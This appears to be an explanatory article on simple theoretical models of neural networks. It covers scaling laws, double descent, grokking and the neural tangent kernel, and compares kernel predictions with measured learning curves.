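# Simple unified models of neural networks: what they predict and where they fail

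## What it means for one model to explain neural networks

A unified model of neural networks is one set of assumptions and equations from which several behaviours of trained networks follow. Engineers still design neural networks, the programs behind current language models, image recognition and much else, largely by trial and error, because no accepted theory predicts what a network will do from its design. Researchers have nevertheless proposed several simple models that are meant to explain many behaviours at once. Whether these models succeed depends on which behaviours need explaining and what counts as an explanation.

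### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Theorists write the function as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters.

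Training means finding a good $\theta$. It starts from small random values and needs a loss, a number $L(\theta)$ that measures how wrong the outputs are on examples with known answers; the average squared error is a common choice. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and gradient descent takes repeated steps downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

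Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most practitioners estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the descent noisy, hence the name "stochastic gradient descent". Theorists often let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, so that the steps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys a differential equation.

The training loss is measured on the examples used to compute these steps, and the test loss is measured on examples held out from training. Generalisation means performance on the held-out examples.

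Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a learning system into its architecture, data, task (the loss) and learning rule, and point out that all four can be observed directly. An experimenter can record every weight and every gradient at every step. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. The equations are explicit but nonlinear and coupled, there may be hundreds of billions of parameters, and no one has yet found a simple description of natural data.

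### Loss that falls with scale

The most orderly fact about large networks concerns the loss itself. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Where only the number of parameters $N$ held performance back, the test loss followed

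$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076$$

with $N_c$ a constant. An empirical power law of this kind, relating loss to model size, data or computing power, is a scaling law. On a graph with logarithmic axes it is a straight line, and the exponent is the steepness of the line. Data and compute gave lines of their own, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.050.

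These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only about 0.95. Halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters, if the trend continued that far. Kaplan and colleagues note that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no bend within the range they covered, six orders of magnitude in $N$. The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

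Kaplan and colleagues obtained the exponents by fitting curves, without a theory of where they come from. Six years later, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still treats the power-law form and the values of the exponents as unexplained.

### Generalisation that classical statistics did not expect

Statistical learning theory, the classical account of learning from examples, ties generalisation to capacity, roughly the ease with which a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains its central theorem: if the capacity is finite and the sample large enough, then with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on the sample as on new data. In practice, the theory recommends a class small enough for this guarantee to be meaningful but large enough to contain a function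 that fits the data. A plot of test error against capacity should then be U-shaped. Modern networks work well even though their capacity is far into the range where this curve predicts high test error.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The network fitted the training set perfectly both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about the 10% expected from guessing. Random labels lengthened the training only by a small constant factor.

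The architecture, optimiser and parameter count were the same in both runs, so no measure of capacity that depends only on those can explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Explicit regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting, does not explain the difference either. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, test accuracy rose only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

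Belkin, Hsu and colleagues then extended the U to the right in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). One of their models was a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusted only the weights on its $N$ random features. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. As $N$ grew, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model had just enough features to fit every training example and, in this experiment, had no predictive ability. Past that point the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. This pattern is called double descent, and the peak marks the interpolation threshold.

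Belkin and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. At the threshold, the fitted function has to bend sharply to pass through every data point. With more features, many functions fit the data perfectly, and their training procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. In a toy case with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 cut the scaled size of the coefficients from about 695 to 159. Ordinary two-layer networks gave a qualitatively similar curve on the digits, as did random forests, which are not neural networks.

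How much of this is peculiar to neural networks is a matter of dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces both the fitting of noise and double descent with simple linear models, and argues that older theory covers them. He cites a limit on the gap between true and training error, which fails with a chance of no more than $\delta$:

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\left(\frac{-\ln\left[\delta\,P(h)\right]}{2n}\right)^{1/2}$$

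$R(h)$ is the expected error of the function $h$, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on the $n$ training examples, $\Delta$ is the range of the error measure, and $P(h)$ is a weight we assign to $h$ before seeing the data. The size of the class does not appear in the bound, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if training ends at a function with a high prior weight, such as one that compresses to a small file.

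Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that appeals to this sort of simplicity explain much. The classical theorem linked generalisation to simple classes of functions, whereas a low norm or a short description is a property of an individual function. They argue that calling such a function "simple" hides an assumption that nobody has defended. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, but it takes the end point of training as given. Why gradient descent, on natural data, should end at functions of the favoured kind is still an open question, and a model of training is the place to look for an answer.

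A network's test performance can also improve long after it has fitted the training data, which makes the puzzle harder. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this effect grokking. In *Grokking*, they trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test half hardly changed for 100,000 steps, then rose to near perfection at close to a million. The amount of training data and regularisation both affect grokking. On another task, with the training set at 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, and weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions.

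Evidence of grokking in language models is less direct. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters and found that scores on related benchmark questions rose some time after the loss on groups of training texts levelled off. These delays came at different times for different groups, so the model did not grok all at once. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, report delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. Language models see most of their training text about once, so neither result reproduces the long, repeated training on a small table that Power and colleagues studied.

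### Regular patterns in the course of training

Learning also follows regular patterns less dramatic than grokking. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial transient, the loss of a language model falls predictably with the number of training steps. Its distance from its final value shrinks as a power law with exponent about 0.76. The constants barely depend on the size of the model, so we can roughly predict the rest of a curve from its early part. Simon and colleagues collect further cases, such as the tendency of networks to learn simple components of a task before complicated ones. When each gradient step uses the full dataset, the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, typically climbs and then hovers near $2/\eta$, in quite different architectures.

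A bound on the final error does not help explain these patterns. Explaining them requires following the parameters, or some summary of them, through training.

### What counts as success

The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Physicists derive it by assuming infinitely many particles that take up no room and do not attract one another. No real gas meets these assumptions, but the law still describes the air in a room very well. It fails for a gas close to condensing, and engineers know when to stop using it. It also doesn't give the position of any one molecule. A simple model of neural networks can be just as useful despite equally false assumptions, if we know where it fails and use it to predict a network's overall behavior rather than the details of its individual parts.

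One of those terms is that the theory should predict a number before anyone measures it. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 summarises measurements, and textbook treatments such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) correctly present the scaling laws as functions fitted to test data. Retrodiction, which means deriving a result already known, is worth more than a fit. Boyle's law was an empirical regularity long before anyone explained it, and the explanation is no less valuable for coming later. But a theorist who knows the answer can adjust assumptions until the model produces it, and everyone who now builds a model of neural networks knows about double descent and power laws. A stronger test is to compute a quantity from independent measurements and then compare it with training runs.

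Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come close to this standard. They start from two properties of a body of text. The correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens the noise in the measured correlations is about $P^{-1/2}$, so a network can pick up dependencies only out to a distance $n^*$ at which $n^{*-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2}$. That gives $n^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is about $n^{*-\gamma}$, or

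$$L(P) - L_\infty \approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a set of machine-written short stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, and from these predicted an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, drawn from Wikipedia, they predicted 0.141. They then trained models from scratch, and the observed exponents overlapped the predicted ranges when they fitted up to ten of the first twelve points of the TinyStories curve and all eight points of the WikiText curve.

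Cagnetta and colleagues derived this number without tuning any parameter to the learning curve, which few results in the field can match. But the result has two weaknesses. They assume the two power laws in the text because the data appear to follow them. They also estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks, because nobody can count every long context directly, though quite different kinds of model gave matching curves.

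They also state the limits of their model, which is a second thing to ask of any model. Their tests cover dependencies over a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the formula holds at trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 or more. They expect it to fail for shallow networks. A model without stated limits is hard to refute, because its defenders can always declare a failure out of scope afterwards.

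A model can correctly predict how networks behave on average without predicting what one particular network will do. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) extrapolates measured learning speeds to predict which model sizes will grok in arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked shrank as $p$ grew. At $p = 193$, 197 and 199, no size in the sample showed the grokking delay in all ten runs, which differed only in their random seed. Test loss is also an average, taken over examples, so two networks with the same test loss can disagree on any given input.

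### The case for a mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that a theory meeting such standards is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion under forces, and the forecast has drawn criticism, for instance in *Quick Paper Review* on the forum LessWrong. They rest it on five lines of evidence:

- special cases of learning that theorists can solve exactly;
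- limits, such as infinite width, in which the behaviour of a network simplifies;
- simple empirical laws for aggregate quantities, scaling laws among them;
- theories of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which engineers choose by hand) that separate their effects from the rest of training;
- behaviours that recur across architectures, datasets and tasks.

Simon and colleagues also list seven properties the theory should have. It should be fundamental, in that it starts from the equations of training, and mathematical. It should be predictive, with claims backed by simple, repeatable experiments, and comprehensive enough to describe the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. It should be intuitive and useful. It should also be humble, by which they mean explicit about where it stops applying.

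Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet meets the whole list. Theorists rely mainly on two kinds of model. Deep linear networks are nonlinear in their parameters but can represent only linear functions of the data, while linearised networks can represent nonlinear functions of the data but are linear in their parameters. Real networks are nonlinear in both. Simon and colleagues concede that "no unified framework has emerged" for these networks, only a growing collection of solvable models that each capture part of the dynamics.

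To assess these models fairly, we have to ask the same four questions about each. What does it assume about the network, the data and the training? What does it derive, and how much of that was already known? How has it been tested, and how closely did its predictions match the measurements? Where does it fail?

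## The network treated as linear in its weights

Linearised networks are models whose output is linear in their weights. They are based on one assumption, that the weights change so little during training that each weight's effect on the output stays constant. Training then follows a linear equation that can be solved exactly. Theorists have used the solution to derive the order in which a network learns, its test error and double descent.

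### From weights to a kernel

Write $\theta_0$ for the random weights at the start of training. A first-order Taylor expansion around them gives

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ contains one number for each weight, and these numbers depend on the input $x$. They act as fixed features of the input, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. The features can be nonlinear functions of $x$, so the linearised network can still fit curves.

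Now train it by gradient flow on the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the correct answer for example $x_i$. The weights follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with the gradient at $x$ gives the motion of the output:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

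The weights no longer appear, leaving only $K$. It is a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and here the similarity determines how much an error on $x_i$ changes the prediction on $x$. If $K(x,x_i)=0$, learning from $x_i$ does not change the prediction on $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, which is still its name, usually shortened to NTK.

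On the training set, collect the errors $f(x_i)-y_i$ into a vector $r$ and the values $K(x_i,x_j)$ into a matrix. The equation becomes $dr/dt = -Kr$. A symmetric matrix like this one splits into independent directions, its eigenvectors, and the error along each of them shrinks without affecting the others:

$$r_k(t) = r_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

Each such component is a mode, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the rate at which the network learns it. A mode with eigenvalue 1 loses half its error in 0.69 units of time, and a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 takes 69. Stopping training early therefore fits the modes with large eigenvalues and leaves those with small eigenvalues, where noise does the most harm, largely unfitted. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a theoretical reason for early stopping, which engineers already used to limit overfitting.

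If every eigenvalue is positive and training runs to the end, the linearised network fits all the labels, random ones included. Its prediction on a new input is then

$$f(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{i,j} K(x,x_i)\,(K^{-1})_{ij}\,\big(y_j - f(x_j;\theta_0)\big)$$

Apart from the starting function $f(x;\theta_0)$, this is kernel regression, a standard statistical method. Statisticians often add a small number $\delta$, called the ridge, to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. The ridge keeps the fit from being exact, and its effect is very similar to that of stopping training early.

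### Why very wide networks stay near their starting point

Nothing in the derivation guarantees that the features stay fixed in a real network. The guarantee comes from width, together with a particular way of scaling the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear rule, and $a_j$ and $w_j$ are the trainable weights, which start with a typical size of 1. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, a small change in any one weight changes the output by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ times as much, and gradient descent moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 units, each output weight $a_j$ moves by about 0.01, which shifts the output by about 0.0001. These 10,000 shifts are all in the useful direction, so they add up to about 1. The output can therefore change as much as the task requires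 even though no single unit changes noticeably.

The kernel of this network is an average over its $m$ units. When $m$ is large, this average starts close to a fixed value, whatever the random initial weights, and training barely changes it because each unit barely changes. Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for fully connected networks of any fixed depth as the widths go to infinity. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinear rule and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant throughout training.

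Theorists call this the lazy regime because the network's internal features stay as they were before training. Infinitely wide networks do change their features under a different scaling of initial weights and learning rates, so width alone does not produce the lazy regime.

### A formula for the test error

The kernel also has modes over the whole distribution of inputs, not just over the training set. These are functions $\phi_i$, uncorrelated with one another, that satisfy

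$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

Any target function is a sum $\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, where $v_i$ measures how much of the target lies in mode $i$. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) starts from a quantity called learnability. The learnability $L_i$ of mode $\phi_i$ is the average overlap between $\phi_i$ and the function that kernel regression returns when $\phi_i$ alone is the target. It ranges from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned).

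Without a ridge, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples. Kernel regression projects the target onto a space of functions with $n$ dimensions, one for each example, and a projection onto $n$ dimensions has $n$ units of overlap to share out. Changing the kernel can move learnability from one mode to another but cannot create any. The modes share it according to

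$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \sum_i L_i = n$$

The second equation fixes $\kappa$, which marks the boundary between the modes that the kernel mostly learns ($\lambda_i$ well above $\kappa$) and those it mostly misses. The expected test error, for labels without noise, is

$$E = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\;\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\,v_i^2$$

The sum is the part of the target that kernel regression misses on average over training sets. The prefactor, which is never below 1, accounts for the difference between the function learned from any one training set and that average. If the labels carry noise of variance $\epsilon^2$, this variance is added to the sum before the prefactor is applied.

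*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) had derived an equivalent formula using a harder method from statistical physics. The conservation of learnability is a theorem, but the rest is an estimate because Simon, Dickens and colleagues assume that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables with the same variances.

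Suppose a kernel has 1 mode with eigenvalue 1, 10 modes with eigenvalue 0.1 and 100 modes with eigenvalue 0.01, and that we have 15 noiseless examples. The learnabilities add up to 15 when $\kappa = 0.1$. Their squares add up to 4.15, so the prefactor is $15/(15-4.15) \approx 1.38$. The last column gives the error for a target of total power 1 ($\sum_i v_i^2 = 1$) lying entirely in one group of modes.

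| Modes | Eigenvalue | Learnability of each | Learnability of the group | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.09 | 1.14 |

About 60% of the learnability goes to the hundred weakest modes, but the kernel learns almost nothing about any one of them. For a target in this group, the error is 1.14. A function that predicts zero everywhere would have an error of 1, so training on 15 examples gives worse predictions than training on none. This happens because the kernel attributes the weak modes' signal to stronger modes. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that the first few examples raise the error for every mode whose eigenvalue is below $\sum_j\lambda_j^2/(2\sum_j\lambda_j)$. That threshold is 0.185 here, so the error in the middle group also rises at first, before falling to 0.35.

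The formula also applies to Zhang and colleagues' experiment with correct and random labels. In the lazy picture, both runs had the same kernel and eigenvalues but different $v_i$. Random labels are pure noise, so no kernel can learn them, while the correct labels may lie largely in strong modes.

Canatar and colleagues give a milder example from handwritten digits. Learning to tell 0 from 1 takes fewer training examples than learning to tell 8 from 9. The kernel's eigenvalues are almost the same on the two tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lies in the modes with the largest eigenvalues.

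### Double descent and early stopping

Double descent follows from the prefactor. No learnability exceeds 1, so $\sum_i L_i^2$ cannot exceed $\sum_i L_i = n$, with equality only when every learnability is 0 or 1. The prefactor is then infinite because its denominator, $n-\sum_i L_i^2$, is zero. This happens when all $n$ units of learnability go to only $n$ modes, either because the kernel has no other modes or because its eigenvalues drop steeply after the $n$th.

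The random-feature model of Belkin and colleagues had $N$ features, so it had at most $N$ modes. For simplicity, suppose the modes have equal eigenvalues. If $N$ is larger than $n$, each mode has learnability $n/N$ and the prefactor is $N/(N-n)$. If $N$ is smaller than $n$, every mode has learnability 1 and the prefactor is $n/(n-N)$. With their 10,000 training examples, the prefactor is 2 at 5,000 features, 10 at 9,000, infinite at 10,000, 11 at 11,000, 2 at 20,000 and 1.1 at 100,000. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where Belkin and colleagues found it.

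In this example with equal eigenvalues and clean labels, the error has no peak, because the missed part of the target vanishes faster than the prefactor grows to infinity. A peak requires noise. Canatar and colleagues confirmed both cases in simulations with 800 features. They also show that any part of the target that the kernel cannot express acts as noise, so a peak can appear even when every label is correct. Adding a ridge removes the peak. In their setting, the best ridge equals the variance of the noise, and with that ridge the error falls steadily as the number of examples grows.

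The peak also appears when the model stays fixed and the amount of data grows. For example, we can use the strongest mode of the earlier 111-mode kernel as the target and add label noise of variance 0.01. With 15 examples, the test error, including the noise in the test labels, is about 0.025. With 110 examples, about seven times as many, the prefactor rises to about 111 and the error to 1.1, which is more than forty times the error with 15 examples. With 222 examples, the prefactor falls to 2 and the error to 0.02.

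The NTK itself may have a further peak in test error. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) analysed a network with one hidden layer, whose kernel is the sum of one part from the first layer's weights and another from the second's. The second part has no more modes than the hidden layer has units, so it has its own threshold when the width is comparable to the number of examples. The number of parameters is then roughly the square of the number of examples. They calculated that test error rises a second time there under some conditions, and observed this in finite networks trained by gradient descent. Few theories of double descent have produced a new prediction of this kind.

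The same equations account for an effect known as the deep bootstrap. If we stop a network after a given number of steps, its test error hardly depends on the size of the training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues treat a ridge $\delta$ as equivalent to stopping after a time $\tau = n/\delta$. With a ridge, the condition on $\kappa$ becomes

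$$n = \sum_i L_i + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}$$

Early in training, $\delta$ is large and the second term dominates, so $\kappa \approx \delta/n = 1/\tau$. The error then depends on the training time and not on the number of examples. Later, $\kappa$ reaches the minimum that the data allow, and more training does not help. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared curves from an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with curves from kernel regression on digits and found that they had the same shape. This match is a retrodiction, but it needed no new assumption.

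### Predicted and measured test error

Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formula with trained networks of four hidden layers, each 500 units wide. Some targets were modes on a circle, a hypercube and a sphere. Others were two-class tasks from MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, and CIFAR-10. The measured learnabilities and test errors were close to the predicted curves in every case. In one experiment they narrowed the network to 20 units per layer, and the results still agreed with the predictions.

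Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25 inputs. The network matched the prediction until there were enough training examples for the finite number of weights to matter.

These predictions require the eigenvalues, the modes and the target's coefficients $v_i$, which is why researchers sometimes call such a formula an "omniscient" risk estimate. For the image tasks, both groups computed the modes numerically from a large sample and then expressed the labels in terms of them. Anyone with enough labelled data to do that could also measure the test error directly.

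Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, cut this list down considerably. Their method applies to kernels that do not change when we rotate the inputs, which include the NTK of an ordinary fully connected network. They start from the covariance of the data, which gives a set of principal directions with variances $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ The modes of the kernel, they propose, are close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian data, along these directions. A polynomial of degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has the eigenvalue

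$$\lambda_\alpha = c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where $|\alpha|$ is the total degree and the constant $c_{|\alpha|}$ comes from the kernel. A product of two strong directions therefore has a larger eigenvalue than a product of two weak ones, and kernel regression learns it from fewer examples. Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. They then used it to predict learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a large synthetic relative of CIFAR-10), on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet, without ever building a kernel matrix, and the measured curves agreed well.

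They also report that the approximation fails unless the kernel is broad compared with the spread of the data and the data look roughly Gaussian. For the NTK of networks that replace negative values with zero, the data must also vary in many directions. The data become less Gaussian, and the match worse, from CIFAR to house numbers to MNIST to tables of measurements, the reverse of what one might expect. The method still needs labels to find the $v_i$. We can predict from the covariance which functions a kernel learns easily, but not whether the task is one of them.

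If the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients both fall off as power laws, the formula predicts that test error also falls as a power law, so it could explain scaling laws.

Most of these experiments test predictions of the error from the kernel, and those predictions have been largely accurate. Whether a practical network behaves like its kernel is a separate question.

### Where practical networks depart from the kernel

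Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on CIFAR-10, in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). The finite networks were either fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 units, or convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The results depended on the architecture. The infinite fully connected network, computed exactly through its kernel, outperformed the finite one. Averaging the outputs of several finite networks closed the gap, so the finite networks had done worse mainly because of random variation between training runs.

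For convolutional networks that average over all positions before the output, the finite networks instead did better than their kernels, and averaging several networks widened the lead. Preprocessing the images brought the kernel to within 1–2 percentage points of a single network. When Lee and colleagues linearised the finite network, it trained extremely slowly. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. They also found that weight decay and large learning rates, both routine in practice, stop even wide networks from matching their kernels.

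The better method at 50,000 examples may be the worse one at a million, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared scaling exponents instead of results at a single dataset size. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and fitted the same data with two kernels, one computed from the network's initial weights and the other its infinite-width limit. All three used the same training procedure and a weight scaling that makes them agree at infinite width.

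Test error fell as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the finite network's initial kernel. Halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, about 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and about 42 times for the initial kernel. The network's exponent stayed above both of these kern

 exponents when its width or learning rate changed. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Tripling the learning rate raised the exponent to 0.333, and cutting the rate to a tenth lowered the exponent to 0.262.

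Since the network and kernel must agree in the limit of infinite width, a very wide network should do worse than a moderately wide one. Vyas and colleagues observed this when they widened a five-layer network to as many as 4,096 channels, using 1,000 house-number images. Its performance first improved and then declined towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

Vyas and colleagues also followed the kernel during training. Earlier work had suggested that it changes quickly at first and then settles. If so, we could freeze it once it settled and apply the theory from there. In their experiments, the kernel kept improving through most of training and as the network saw more data. A kernel taken from a network that had trained on a fixed number of examples still had a worse exponent than the network. We can avoid assuming a fixed kernel by expanding again around the current weights at every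 step, but then we have to measure the kernel during training instead of computing it beforehand.

Dataset size probably explains much of why the narrow networks of Simon, Dickens and colleagues matched the theory when others did not. Vyas and colleagues point out that the theorems apply when the width is far larger than the number of training examples, but in practical networks it is far smaller. Architecture also matters, since the good matches come mostly from fully connected networks and the clearest failures come from convolutional ones.

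*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) examines how wide a network must be before the guarantees apply. One guarantee, for a fast training method called natural gradient descent, requires the features $\nabla_\theta f$ to stay nearly the same when the weights move a certain distance from their initial values. The paper reports a measure of this change, which is 0 for an exactly linear model and must not exceed 0.5 for the guarantee to hold. For a shallow network with 16 training points, it was above 0.5 even at a width of ten million. For a practical image network with 400 training images, it was larger by many orders of magnitude.

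This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast training, and Wenger and colleagues tested it at random points around the starting weights, not along the path training takes. They showed that the guarantee does not cover these networks, but the networks could still train almost linearly. They also tested methods built on the kernel picture for estimating uncertainty and learning several tasks in sequence, and the picture did not lead to better algorithms there either.

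Depth also limits how well the theory applies. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, found that a deep network's agreement with the theory depends on the size of its initial weights. If they are large, gradients grow from layer to layer, and the kernel changes a great deal during training. The kernel also varies widely between random starts, and this variation grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. If the initial weights are small, the kernel behaves as the theory requires at any depth, but gradients shrink and deep networks soon become impossible to train. Several researchers recommend a narrow range between the two for deep networks. In that range, the theory describes the average network, but individual networks can differ from it noticeably.

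In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (November 2025), St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi re-evaluated two of the standard complaints about the kernel. The first is that features do not change in the lazy regime. They showed experimentally that, as the width grows, the change in each hidden unit vanishes but the combined change of the whole layer does not. They also proved that the last hidden layer does not stay constant. The second complaint is that the kernel of a very deep network gives predictions that no longer depend on the data. They avoid this by letting the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

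Both results refine the theory of the limit, and the first makes the word "lazy" somewhat misleading. Neither closes the gap that Vyas and colleagues measured, because a layer can move as a whole without changing the kernel or the learning curve predicted from it.

### Fine-tuning as a favourable case

The linear approximation suits fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a new and usually small task, better than training from scratch. The weights start from a good solution and so need to move less, and the features are already learned from the original data. The kernel formula can therefore apply even if the original training was far from lazy.

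Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the kernel description on 14 language tasks. They wanted to know why a model with 100 million parameters or more does not overfit when fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples. Fine-tuning often followed the kernel description when they posed a task as filling in a missing word, the format used in the model's original training. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites results in vision and language in which kernel regression with the pretrained network's NTK performs about as well as fine-tuning.

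Fine-tuning is often close to linear, but not always. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues tried to remove the exceptions. They add a penalty on the distance between the current and pretrained weights, and prove a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its linearisation. Their main experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters.

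A penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and the linearised model from 1.47 to 1.12 on a test of grammatical judgement, and from 2.79 to 2.30 on a test of sentiment. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on either test. A penalty of 50 brought the outputs closer still but lowered accuracy on the grammar test by five points. A weak penalty of 0.1, however, increased the distance on the sentiment test to 3.40. At strength 10 the penalty made fine-tuning more linear, but the distance on the grammar test was still three-quarters of what it was without the penalty.

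Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose predicting how well fine-tuning will work from the eigenvalues of the kernel, computed from just 32 examples before training. They use the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Across four datasets, a lower ratio went with higher accuracy, but within a dataset the ratio had little predictive value. On Yelp reviews, it varied by a factor of about 100 depending on which weights were chosen for training, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The researchers attribute this to a constant in the measure that should change with the number and kind of trained weights. Another possible reason, based on the kernel formula, is that the ratio depends only on the eigenvalues, while the error also depends on where the target lies.

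### Failures the model can compute

Within the lazy regime, the equations also predict some failures quantitatively. One is the parity problem. The inputs are strings of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target depends on whether the number of $+1$s is odd or even. A kernel that treats all directions alike must divide its learnability among a huge number of similar functions, and full parity comes last among $2^{d-1}$ of them when $d$ is odd. Its learnability is therefore at most $n/2^{d-1}$, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues conclude that

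$$E \ge \left(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)^2$$

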